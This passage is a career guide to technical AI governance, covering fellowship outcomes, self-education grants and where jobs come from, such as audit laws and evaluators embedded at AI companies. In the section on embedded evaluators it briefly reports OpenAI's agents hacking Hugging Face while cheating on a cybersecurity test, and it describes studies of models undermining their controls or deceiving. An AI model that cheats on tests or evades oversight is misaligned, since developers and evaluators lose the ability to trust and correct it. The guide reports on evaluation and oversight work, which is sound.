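Comparing applications by their expected return per hour is simpler. If two fellowships would each be worth £12,500 more to someone than their alternative, a 4% chance of a place that takes 22 hours to pursue is worth about £23 an hour, and a 3% chance that takes three hours is worth £125 an hour. The three-hour application should come first, even though that programme is harder to get into.

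### What alumni go on to do

When advertising its summer 2026 round, MATS said about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. For its winter 2027 round, it gives a figure of 75% for alumni who finished before 2026. The drop might reflect larger recent cohorts or a change in how MATS counts, so it does not show that outcomes have worsened.

The main problem with such figures is that successful people are more likely to answer surveys. In MATS's 2024 survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 72 alumni (46% of those eligible) replied, and 78% of respondents were doing alignment work. The share among all eligible alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but if half of the non-respondents were, the share would be 63%.

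The unbranded site's results from a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni are harder to trust. In every cohort, at least 83% of respondents supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and at least half at a leading AI company. These shares add up to more than 100%, so either the categories overlap or somebody coded the answers wrongly. Asked what MATS had done for them, 32 people named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. According to the accompanying commentary, skills came up less often than connections, but the site's own table shows the opposite.

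Chris Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, Pivotal and IAPS. A preliminary analysis suggested that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits.

Clay calls this result directional and gives good reasons for caution. He used AI tools to extract the data, had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and judged individual cases by eye. He estimates that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni, because he could include only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who went back to an unrelated job has less reason to mention it. He also estimates that about 30 of the alumni worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, which some people in the field would consider harmful.

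The size of the field is another reason to doubt that 80% of all fellows stay. If 2,000 to 2,500 people graduate from research fellowships in 2026 and 80% remain, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join a field that had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. Some will have done two fellowships or will count as staying because they are on a degree course, and the field is growing. But the field would have to more than double in a year to employ them all. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also suggests that the overall share is lower than 80%, especially for short or remote programmes.

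A second fellowship is fairly common; 11% of people in Clay's data did one. The share was highest for ERA, at 20%, and was 7% for MATS. On the governance side, 13 people had done both GovAI and ERA, and nine had done both GovAI and IAPS. Clay considers repeat fellowships inefficient. A commenter replied that a fellowship is in effect a career-change grant with a mentor, and that some people need six months instead of three. This seems fair for an engineer who has to learn how governments work, though it also means people should not budget for one fellowship followed immediately by a job.

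As with courses, even a perfect count of where alumni work would not show what the fellowships caused, because nobody has compared fellows with similar people who missed out. MATS could start by comparing its fellows with the people on its waiting list, all of whom mentors had ranked as people they might take. The list held 63 people in summer 2026, according to the unbranded site.

### Three months or four weeks

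One reason for a long trial is that research takes weeks to get started. GovAI fellows take two weeks to settle on a question, and MATS fellows traditionally submit a research plan only midway through the programme. A four-week trial with the same design would end soon after the main research began. It would show whether someone can learn a subject quickly and propose a sensible project, but not what they do when their first method fails. Few employers would learn much from the work produced in that time, either.

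Even three months seems short, given the extensions that fellowships offer. MATS funds a further 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month and accepts more than 80% of those who apply for the extension, while Pivotal offers up to six months and accepted about 90% in a recent cohort. Developing a verification method that can withstand a hostile data-centre owner could easily take that long.

Someone with a job might manage a four-week placement with annual leave or a short unpaid break, whereas few employers will hold a post open for three months. A person who dislikes the work also finds out two months sooner. Short trials let hosts assess more people. A mentor with one hour a week could supervise one fellow for 12 weeks or three in turn for four weeks each. If one newcomer in five is well suited to the work, the mentor's chance of meeting at least one such person rises from 20% to 49%. The advantage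 is smaller in practice, because each newcomer needs extra help at the start and a short trial makes it harder to tell who is well suited.

All the fellowships described here last longer than four weeks, so people who want a four-week trial have to arrange it themselves, ideally with a specialist who agrees to read the result. The application timetables of the larger programmes leave enough time for this. In its summer 2026 round, GovAI held work tests in January and gave final decisions in March. Someone who applies this November could do a four-week project over the winter and withdraw before the interview if they disliked the work.

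## Self-education grants

A self-education grant pays an individual to study or retrain, full time or part time, with no employer involved. It can cover living expenses such as rent for someone who needs more than a few weeks of leave and has no fellowship place.

With a self-education grant, the recipient decides what to study and how, and the funder mainly hopes they will do useful work afterwards. Similar kinds of funding are more restrictive. A scholarship pays for a degree, so a university sets the syllabus and marks the work. A fellowship stipend comes with a mentor and fixed dates. A research grant pays for a finding, so a recipient who learned a lot but found nothing would probably disappoint the funder.

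In practice, funders mix these categories. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* covers doctorates and unpaid internships as well as private study. A BlueDot *Career Transition Grant* is legally a "fellowship grant", although recipients write their own plans.

### From the Long-Term Future Fund to BlueDot

In 2022, *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* suggested the Long-Term Future Fund as a possible source of funding for self-education. The fund pooled donations and specialised in small, early grants, in later years mostly for work on AI risk. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that it paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 37% of all applications, or half of those that passed an initial screening, and its median response time was 29 days. These figures include grants to organisations,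 so the figures for individuals may have differed.

The Long-Term Future Fund later became harder for individuals to rely on. In 2023, unsure of its future income, it temporarily set aside the weakest grants that had cleared its bar, about 40% of the total. In 2025, after a pause in grantmaking, EA Funds, which ran the fund, prioritized charities and told other applicants to allow extra time.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), the fund's managers considered their other work more valuable, and other funders now make many similar grants. Grants to individuals were also among those that caused legal complications. The managers planned to distribute about $2.8 million of the remaining money themselves, mostly through a new platform, Lightcone Commons, and to give about $0.9 million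 to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

Coefficient Giving's programme is older than the 2022 post. The programme made a grant to Cecil Abungu, a lawyer moving into AI governance, in early 2020, when the organisation was called Open Philanthropy. It was still open in July 2026. BlueDot helped evaluate applications for several weeks from May, but Coefficient Giving made the final decisions.

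BlueDot's grants have changed the most. Its small grants originally went to people on its courses for costs such as web hosting, and typically did not pay applicants for their time. BlueDot raised the maximum to $10,000 in *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. Small grants can now reach $20,000 and cover living costs. In March 2026, BlueDot was still designing its larger transition grants, under the name *The Bridge*. By late 2026, it had awarded 84 of them, worth $5.3 million.

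### Schemes open in late 2026

Individuals can apply to at least five schemes on a rolling basis. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* are the quickest. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* mainly supports new projects but also lists training for researchers and practitioners among the things it funds. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators recommend applicants to a group of donors, who split the cost of any grant that several of them want to make.

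| Scheme | Who can apply | Size | Decision time | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | People in any country, at any career stage | Not stated | Aims for six weeks | Applicants must lack adequate funding elsewhere; recipients report other income |
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Anyone taking a "promising next step"; members of its community have better odds | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | Recipients send a report within 60 days of finishing |
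| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | People ready to retrain full time | $20,000–$200,000 | About 2 weeks | No other job; weekly updates; recipients who find a job return what is left |
| Transformative AI Fund | Individuals and organisations | Usually $10,000–$150,000 | None promised yet | Mostly early-stage projects |
| Lightcone Commons | Individuals and organisations | Not fixed | About 23 January 2027 for the next round | Each donor can set restrictions |

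BlueDot's transition grants average about $63,000, and Rapid Grants about $3,200. Someone who wants to keep a part-time job can't take a transition grant, and BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's or a doctorate. Coefficient Giving has funded part-time study and degrees.

An applicant's country can also rule out a scheme. China and India are among the more than 20 countries where BlueDot cannot send money, and Lightcone Commons considers it nearly impossible to pay people in India or Russia. Coefficient Giving is therefore probably the better first option for a chip engineer in India.

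Manifund, a nonprofit funding platform, gives budgets to "regrantors", specialists who each choose whom to fund. Manifund (2025) said their grants were usually between $5,000 and $50,000. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, but the 2026 programme depended on Manifund raising the money. Other small schemes open and close over time. Manifund's *Find funding, fast* listed a $1 million round by grantmaking.ai that closed to applicants in July 2026, and $10,000 grants from the AI researcher Leo Gao. Gao set no deadline but mostly wanted to fund alignment.

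### An application, step by step

Suppose a network security engineer needs $20,000 to spend four months learning to verify what data centres are computing. The grant requirements below come from Coefficient Giving and BlueDot.

The engineer first needs a plan. Coefficient Giving allows 250 words for the proposal and another 250 for a personal statement, which leaves no room for a survey of the field. A proposal to "learn about compute governance" would be too vague to be useful to a reviewer. The engineer could instead propose to build a small version of the training classifier described earlier, using a rented graphics processor, and test how easily a customer could fool it. Both funders also want to know how the work might reduce large-scale risk, which is fairly easy to explain for a tool that helps inspectors enforce limits on training.

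BlueDot asks for milestones, meaning outputs, tests and decision points. The engineer might promise a working classifier by week 5, results on disguised workloads by week 10 and a public report by week 14, which leaves about three weeks for job applications. A milestone is useful only if the engineer could miss it, so building a classifier that beats guessing is a better milestone than reading ten papers, which would only show that time had passed.

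The budget might look like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Living costs, four months at $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Renting graphics processors | $1,500 |
| Ten hours of criticism from a specialist at $150 an hour | $1,500 |
| Travel to one conference | $1,000 |
| Total | $20,000 |

This leaves out tax, which BlueDot advises applicants to check with an adviser in their own country. If the engineer owed 20% tax on the whole grant, they would have to ask for $25,000. The application should also explain what the money would change. Coefficient Giving may turn down promising people who can get equivalent support elsewhere, and it may alter a grant if the recipient later has other income. BlueDot only requires that the funding improve the transition, which is a looser test.

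Referees matter more to some funders than to others. BlueDot may contact a referee if their answer could affect its decision, and it may also review a work sample or ask an expert. Coefficient Giving lists a CV and academic transcripts as required materials, but not references. On Manifund, a regrantor's public support can work as a reference. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes two regrantors who added money to a project because a third had endorsed and funded it. The engineer's best referee is probably a colleague who can describe a particular problem the engineer solved.

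The engineer should also say what they will do if the plan fails. Coefficient Giving accepts that plans may be unlikely to work out, provided the applicant has thought about them in reasonable detail. If the classifier is no better than guessing in week 5, the engineer could write up why and switch to protecting model weights, where their existing skills are more useful. If they have no interviews by the end of month four, they could go back to the security industry. Setting that date in advance makes them less likely to run down their savings waiting for replies.

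BlueDot's application form takes about 45 minutes if the applicant already has the plan and evidence. BlueDot then interviews selected applicants about any remaining questions and agrees with them on the grant's amount, duration and milestones.

### What three recipients did

Robi Rahman, whose simulation of decentralised training appears earlier, is the clearest example in technical governance. He had trained as a chemical engineer and was finishing a master's in data science when Open Philanthropy gave him a grant for four months of part-time AI study and internships. During that time, he built software to identify endangered animals for the nonprofit WildTrack and helped write Stanford's 2023 AI Index Report. He then worked as a data scientist at Epoch AI for about two years before joining MIRI's technical governance team.

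Cecil Abungu's first grant paid for a year in which he moved from constitutional law to AI governance, spending six months at each of two research institutes. The second, in late 2021, supported his doctorate on law and AI at Cambridge. His governance work is mostly not technical. Coefficient Giving's profiles of the two men do not include the grant amounts.

Joseph Bloom received $25,000 in July 2023 for six months of research, or about $4,200 a month, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). This was closer to a research grant than a self-education grant, because he had already worked independently for six months on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. He now leads work on model transparency at the AI Security Institute.

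The funders themselves chose to publicise these cases.

### Whether money is the obstacle

The case for self-education grants holds only if lack of money is keeping capable people out of the field, those people can learn what they need without a supervisor, and they then find jobs in it.

Abungu said that without his second grant he would probably have had to do other work to fund his doctorate. Lundin (2026) argues in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that people who can't get funding in time may choose something safer, such as a secure job that does less good. Some people may not realise they can ask for funding. A manager at EA Funds once wrote that requests for a financial cushion during a career change were often exciting but rare.

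Well-paid engineers may face obstacles other than money. When Open Philanthropy invited chip engineers to apply, one commenter who thought he fitted the description said he found policy hard to navigate and considered mentoring crucial. The reply conceded that training routes in technical governance were "still quite nascent". In its description of The Bridge, BlueDot wrote that the field's biggest bottleneck "isn't ideas or funding" but getting the right people to commit fully. BlueDot still offered them money, which makes some sense because a salary is one of the main things they have to give up.

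Grants may also affect when people enter the field more than whether they do. Bryce Cai, a start-up founder who received a grant from Coefficient Giving, estimated that without it he would have moved into AI safety several months later. Gaining those extra months of work is useful, but much less so than gaining a whole career. Coefficient Giving tries to exclude people with other funding and BlueDot does not, so BlueDot's grants probably go more often to people who would have entered the field anyway.

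### Studying without a supervisor

The main weakness of self-study is the lack of expert criticism, and a grant can prolong this for several months. Without that criticism, a grantee might not notice, for example, that a classifier that appears to recognise AI training has only learned to recognise one brand of chip. Isolation also makes it harder to keep going. BlueDot told applicants to an earlier version of its *Career Transition Grants* to plan on talking to people and trying short projects, not "six months alone with a laptop".

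Funders can reply that they now give recipients support as well as money. BlueDot requires weekly updates, holds regular check-ins, and introduces recipients to specialists where it can. This should help BlueDot notice when people are stuck or losing focus, but it is less likely to reveal technical errors, because the person reading the updates may know little about chip security.

The published successes mostly involved working alongside others. Rahman did internships, and Abungu spent his year at research institutes. Cai had planned to work through introductory projects but took an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which then hired him. Alexandra Souly, a software engineer who now tests models at the AI Security Institute, used her grant for a master's degree and a summer of preparation. Only Bloom's grant was for independent research, but he ended up collaborating with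 other researchers. These cases are better evidence for paying people to work near experts than for paying them to study alone.

### Finding a post

Even a skilled recipient may not find a job. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made. Lundin argues that the field has plenty of courses, fellowships and upskilling grants, but far fewer ways to start the organisations that would employ the people who complete them. If so, another hundred grants could mostly increase competition for the same jobs.

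Supporters of the grants can answer that more employers are coming, but the jobs may come too late for people whose grants end soon. Lundin cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended philanthropy, with much of the early money going to AI. That money still has to be donated, and new organisations take time to start hiring. Lundin runs a fund that concentrates on new projects, so he has a reason to stress the shortage of organisations, but the small number of technical governance employers suggests he is right.

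BlueDot counts either a job or "a sustained independent contribution" as a good result. This makes a good result easier to achieve, but recipients who do independent work instead of getting a job have to look for another grant.

### Depending on one funder

A person with one grant and no employer depends on a single funder. In 2021, EA Funds aimed to evaluate most applications to the Long-Term Future Fund within 21 days. In 2025, individuals had to wait behind charities, and in 2026 the fund closed. Someone who had counted on a second grant could have lost their income through no fault of their own. People may also hesitate to publish a conclusion that their only funder would dislike.

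There are more schemes now than in 2022, so a refusal from one is less final. But they are not fully independent. Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Coefficient Giving distributes, also planned to contribute about $5 million of the $15 million to $25 million expected in the first Lightcone Commons round. It is safest to treat each grant as the last and start looking for work well before it ends.

### Evaluations of outcomes

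There appear to be no evaluations of self-education grants for governance, and few of self-education grants in general. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, assessed the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it when making recommendations. It was judging the fund as a place to donate, not measuring how many recipients would have entered the field anyway. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* does not extend the 2023 conclusion to the Transformative AI Fund, which has new managers and a different remit. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), the new fund has agreed to an evaluation, planned for early 2027.

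Manifund has estimated the value of its best result, a $143,000 grant in 2023 to Timaeus, a research organisation that later merged with another and won a $160 million grant. Manifund values its early contribution at $7.6 million, which is 53 times the original sum and more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total. It argues that a few successes can prove a programme's value when most of the benefit comes from rare successes.

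That argument has some force for a portfolio of new organisations. It is much weaker for grants to learners, because the calculation measures how much a later funder was willing to pay, not what happened to a typical recipient. Manifund also picked the example after seeing how it turned out.

Thomas-Walters proposed comparing participants in training programmes with narrowly rejected applicants, and the same method would suit grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate implies that it rejected roughly 330 applications after a proper review in the 16 months to April 2023, which leaves plenty of people to compare. The grants it set apart later that year could be even more useful. Reviewers had already judged those applicants good enough, so any who never received the money missed out because the fund was short of it.

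### What an additional entrant costs

Suppose that a funder makes 100 grants of $20,000 each, and 40 of the recipients enter the field. Dividing $2 million by 40 gives $50,000 per entrant. But if 25 of them would have entered anyway, the grants added only 15 people:

$20,000 / (0.40 − 0.25) ≈ $133,000 for each additional entrant

These percentages are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the second one.

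| Would have entered anyway | Additional entrants per 100 grants | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | $67,000 |
| 25% | 15 | $133,000 |
| 35% | 5 | $400,000 |

A funder that picks the most promising applicants could easily end up in the bottom row, with a placement rate as good as in the top row.

The calculation leaves out the benefit of people entering the field sooner. If the 25 who would have entered anyway each start six months earlier, the field gains 12.5 years of work. If the 15 additional people stay for four years each, they contribute 60 years, so ignoring the earlier starts would miss about a sixth of the total benefit. The calculation could also overstate the benefit, because it assumes that the additional people don't take posts that equally good people would have filled.

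The cost per additional entrant also depends on grant size. At BlueDot's average transition grant of $63,000, the same 15-point increase would cost about $421,000 per additional entrant. An average Rapid Grant of $3,200 would match the $133,000 figure if it raised the recipient's chance of entering by 2.4 percentage points. That seems achievable for someone who uses the money to test a specific doubt about their fit, though a funder would need data on thousands of recipients to detect an effect that small.

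## Where jobs come from and who can take them

People can use a grant or fellowship to learn a skill that nobody is ready to pay for. A job requires a task that somebody must get done, money for it, and an experienced person to supervise whoever does it. A new rule usually creates only the task. In January 2026, for example, the US House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close a loophole that let companies use controlled chips remotely through the cloud, according to 80,000 Hours. To enforce such a rule, a regulator needs engineers who can work out who is renting a chip and what they are doing with it. The vote doesn't provide money to hire those engineers, and a regulator that has none will struggle to train new ones because nobody there has the experience to supervise them.

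### Laws on audits

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) requires companies to hire an outside auditor every year if they have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of these models.

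The audit checks whether a developer has a safety framework and follows it. If the framework requires testing before each release whether a model could help someone build biological weapons, somebody has to find the records, judge whether the test could have detected the danger, and check whether managers acted on the result. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that models used inside the company get around oversight. A model evaluator and a security engineer could each do part of this work. An accountant could confirm that a test took place but probably couldn't judge its quality.

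The Illinois law may create more permanent work inside the companies than among their auditors. A large developer has to write the framework, review it every year and publish a risk summary with each new model. It must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, every three months by default. The agency will need staff who can understand these summaries.

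A federal law could replace the Illinois audit only if its own audit requirements were at least substantially equivalent. Two members of Congress released a draft in June 2026 that would require large developers to retain a federally licensed verifier (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). Replacing the Illinois audit with a federal one would probably preserve the demand for auditors but might change the rules on who can do the work.

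In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills that set up a framework for auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open the register by January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell the audits it covers without registering. Under Senate Bill 813, the state will recognise "independent verification organizations" for their expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813*, the state has until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating them.

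For now, audits are optional for Californian companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told CIO Dive that she expected more "required or expected audits" later. California's record is a reason for caution about planning a career around that forecast. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several bills that lost their audit requirements in the legislature, including the one that became the state's 2025 law on advanced models.

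Business groups opposing the register called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and resources. They had an interest in saying so, but if they are right, there are few experienced auditors to train new ones.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Of these sources of demand, it comes closest to having a task, money and supervisors all in place. The posts its AI Office plans for 2027 still depend on the budget, but they have job descriptions, and new technical staff would join existing specialists.

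### Evaluators inside AI companies

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Outside evaluators have usually tested models shortly before release. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such testing could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies.

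Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The team has six people, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They have desks, company equipment and most of the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic can black out narrow categories of information in what the team publishes but cannot veto publication. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

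OpenAI named four assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six there for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it plans to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- Transluce has a six-week pilot on site. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.
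- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers all four good choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The role is also closer to safety research than to technical governance, because its main purpose is to improve the models.

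The evaluators at OpenAI have less freedom than its chief executive, Sam Altman, first promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The job may involve a good deal of negotiation over access as well as research.

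These placements don't directly create entry-level jobs. The six people at Anthropic already worked for METR. Newcomers would be hard to supervise there, because even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Junior posts are more likely to open in the evaluators' own offices, where someone has to take over the work of colleagues placed at AI companies.

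| Source of demand | Task | Who pays | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law | Yearly audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework | The developer | Audits start in 2028 |
| California laws | Voluntary audits by registered auditors | The company that wants one | Register due by January 2029 |
| European Commission | Evaluations and investigations under the AI Act | EU budget | About 40 posts planned for 2027 |
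| Embedded evaluators | Assessing risks from inside AI companies | Varies; Anthropic pays Accenture | Six METR staff at Anthropic, six Apollo staff at OpenAI |

### How many jobs audits could support

The size of the OpenAI pilot allows a rough estimate. Apollo's six people will work for four months, which comes to two years of one person's time. Suppose that ten developers fall under the Illinois law and that each audit takes as much work:

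10 audits × 6 people × 4/12 of a year = 20 full-time jobs

The number of developers is a guess, and an audit of documents and controls might need fewer people than Apollo's research. But even five times the total would be only 100 jobs, while AI safety research fellowships alone may produce more than 2,000 graduates in 2026. Mandatory audits would be a large change for organisations the size of METR or Apollo, but would not create enough jobs for most of the people now training.

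### Whether established firms will get the work

Audit, consulting and security firms could take much of this work from the specialist nonprofits. They already have clients, insurance and staff who know how to run an audit. The wording of the new laws also suits them. The Illinois General Assembly requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase familiar from accountancy. California exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules for AI auditors.

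Anthropic also chose Accenture as its first named embedded evaluator, with its specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, while the nonprofits it is talking to about pilots would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A firm can use the fees from one evaluation to hire for the next, but a nonprofit that funds its own work has to raise money before it can hire.

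Large firms are more likely to have conflicts of interest. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and several evaluators have signed an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Illinois law bars a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The law's definitions don't include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a partnership like Accenture's would disqualify a firm. The competence requirement protects specialist nonprofits less, because a large firm could meet it by contracting a few experts.

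The objection is probably right about who will sign many of the contracts, especially for routine compliance audits. That is a bigger worry for the nonprofits than for individuals, because an accounting firm would still need people who can judge tests of dangerous capabilities. Those people might have better pay and more colleagues than at a nonprofit, but they would have less say over what to investigate, and their employer might want to keep the client. Newcomers who look only at METR and Apollo may miss some openings.

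Independence rules also limit moves between auditors and the companies they audit. California bars registered auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it. OpenAI includes "cool off periods" in its terms for assessors. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company, so a former employee with Anthropic shares might have to sell them first.

### Government posts

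Government recruitment can stop and start quickly. CAISI, the US testing centre behind three of the job advertisements described earlier, had stopped hiring by the end of September 2026, although neither the law nor the centre's technical needs had obviously changed since it posted them. An applicant who had spent six months preparing for one of those posts would have had to use that preparation elsewhere.

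The UK's AI Security Institute is better able to take on junior staff because it has a large budget and plenty of technical people who could supervise them. However, it is a single employer, and its funding depends on one government.

80,000 Hours expects many new regulatory jobs dealing with AI hardware in the United States over the next few years. Engineers who know how companies make and sell chips would have an advantage in getting them, but this forecast is a poor reason to leave a job now.

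Nationality can rule people out whatever their skills. Some US government jobs require citizenship, and military and intelligence jobs often also require a security clearance, which is slow and hard to get. EU institutions normally hire only citizens of member states. People who already have an American clearance can work for the private contractors that do much of the technical work on intelligence projects, an option most newcomers lack. For everyone else, it makes sense to check the eligibility rules first.

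### Pay and security

Policy jobs pay less than jobs at AI companies, and 80,000 Hours warns that they are also less secure, especially those that depend on government funding, political appointments or short contracts.

These two disadvantages add up. Suppose an engineer leaves an industry job paying $200,000 (an invented figure) for a US standards post at $85,447, the bottom of the pay range mentioned earlier. They give up about $115,000 a year. If the post ends after two years and finding another takes six months, their average pay over the whole period falls to about $68,000 a year. An engineer who budgeted for the lower salary but not the gap could be forced back into industry just as they became useful.

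A nonprofit evaluator that accepts money from an AI company risks its independence, and one that refuses it depends on donors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that the field needs "a viable business model", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on one developer. If adopted, this would make jobs at the nonprofits more secure.

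Well-paid jobs inside AI companies have risks too. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, employees who work with outside evaluators would be wise to get clear written rules on what they may share.

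### Posts that nobody advertises

Small organisations sometimes create a job for a particular person. A newcomer can start by writing to a researcher about their paper, publishing an analysis that people at these organisations read, or proposing a project and finding money for it.

A message to an author works best if it contains something useful. An engineer who has read about the classifier that detects AI training could run the same measurements on a different brand of chip and send the author the results. This takes more effort than asking for a call, but it gives the author a reason to reply and a sample of the engineer's work. The author may still have no money to hire anyone, but the engineer will at least have gained an expert reader.

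80,000 Hours thinks that a widely read analysis can make a newcomer credible. Ben West, who hires generalists, is sceptical of telling everyone to write. In a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), he advises people to show that they have succeeded at the kind of work they want to be hired for. In much of technical governance, following either piece of advice means writing analyses, because think tank researchers do that for a living. A security engineer would do better to publish working code or a flaw they found in a proposed device.

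Joseph Bloom, the grant recipient who now works at the AI Security Institute, is a documented case of the funded-project route. He had independent research to show before anyone funded more of it. Organisations find work in a similar way, with clients able to see their earlier work before committing to something larger. Apollo had tested OpenAI's methods for preventing deceptive behaviour before OpenAI let Apollo's staff in, and METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026, METR also published a proposal for a new assessment of monitoring, and OpenAI linked to it a month later when announcing its preliminary agreement with METR.

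Volunteering can also go on for months without leading to paid work. Emily Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, spent six months redesigning websites for two AI safety organisations while keeping her commercial clients. One was AISafety.com, whose resources Bryce Robertson took over after volunteering. By June 2026, Marais had almost finished both projects and had "some promising leads" but no contracted work. She had followed the advice of two career services, taken a course and attended a conference in London. She also says she has heard of people being exploited because they are worried about AI and expect to have to work for free.

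Marais's account suggests that people should agree on the size of an unpaid project before they start. They could also ask whether the organisation has any budget for a post. Her account doesn't show that volunteering fails, because she is not a technical governance specialist and it stops after six months.

### Applicants in other countries

Embedded evaluation is hard to do from abroad. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's premises, and METR's team has desks at Anthropic. The Illinois law also lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on site. An evaluator in Nairobi or Bangalore might be able to analyse the data but would need a visa, and an employer willing to sponsor it, to get access.

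Work that uses public information is more open, since anyone can study a published export rule, test a downloadable model or look for weaknesses in a design for a verification device. 80,000 Hours says that people without US citizenship can still follow many routes into technical governance, though not the most security-sensitive ones. For someone outside the US, the UK and the EU, remote research for a nonprofit is probably the most realistic first job. A short fellowship abroad can then provide references, though a three-month visa does not give the holder a right to stay and work afterwards.

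Experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety have complained about work tests that require several days in person, which is difficult for applicants who need a visa or have a job elsewhere. These applicants lose little by asking early whether they can do the test remotely.

### Changing career in mid-life

Mid-career engineers are often too senior for an internship but have too little policy experience for a senior policy post. The government fellowships described earlier are useful to them partly because some accept people at any career stage.

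Several experienced people replied to Marais with their own accounts. Karen Maria Alston wondered whether the field was selecting people who can afford long periods of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of her career mentors was leaving because they had family obligations and needed an income. Mark Aiken had spoken to mid-career and senior people who could not find a way into the field after their first courses and fellowships, and he expected some to give up after a year or two.

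Some people suspect that their age counts against them. Brittany Miller said that many people asking questions at an online session on generalists in AI safety were convinced they were experiencing ageism, though she did not claim they were right. She raised this after West wrote that putting "senior" in a job title discourages talented young people and attracts "untalented old people". West replied that he was not reluctant to hire older applicants, had more than 20 years' experience himself, and only wanted a word for skill that did not also suggest age.

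Previous employers can also count against people. In a separate online discussion, a public-health worker with more than 20 years in the field, mostly in government, wrote that several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. It is unclear how common this view is, but it is strange for technical governance, where knowing how officials make decisions is part of the job.

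Some commenters replying to Marais questioned the demand for workers rather than blaming recruiters. Cathy Bogaart, who has over 20 years' experience in communications, said she had also been told that her skills were needed, and concluded that the field might be better staffed than people say. Another commenter argued that nobody would have to do months of unpaid work if demand for generalists were as great as people in the field claim.

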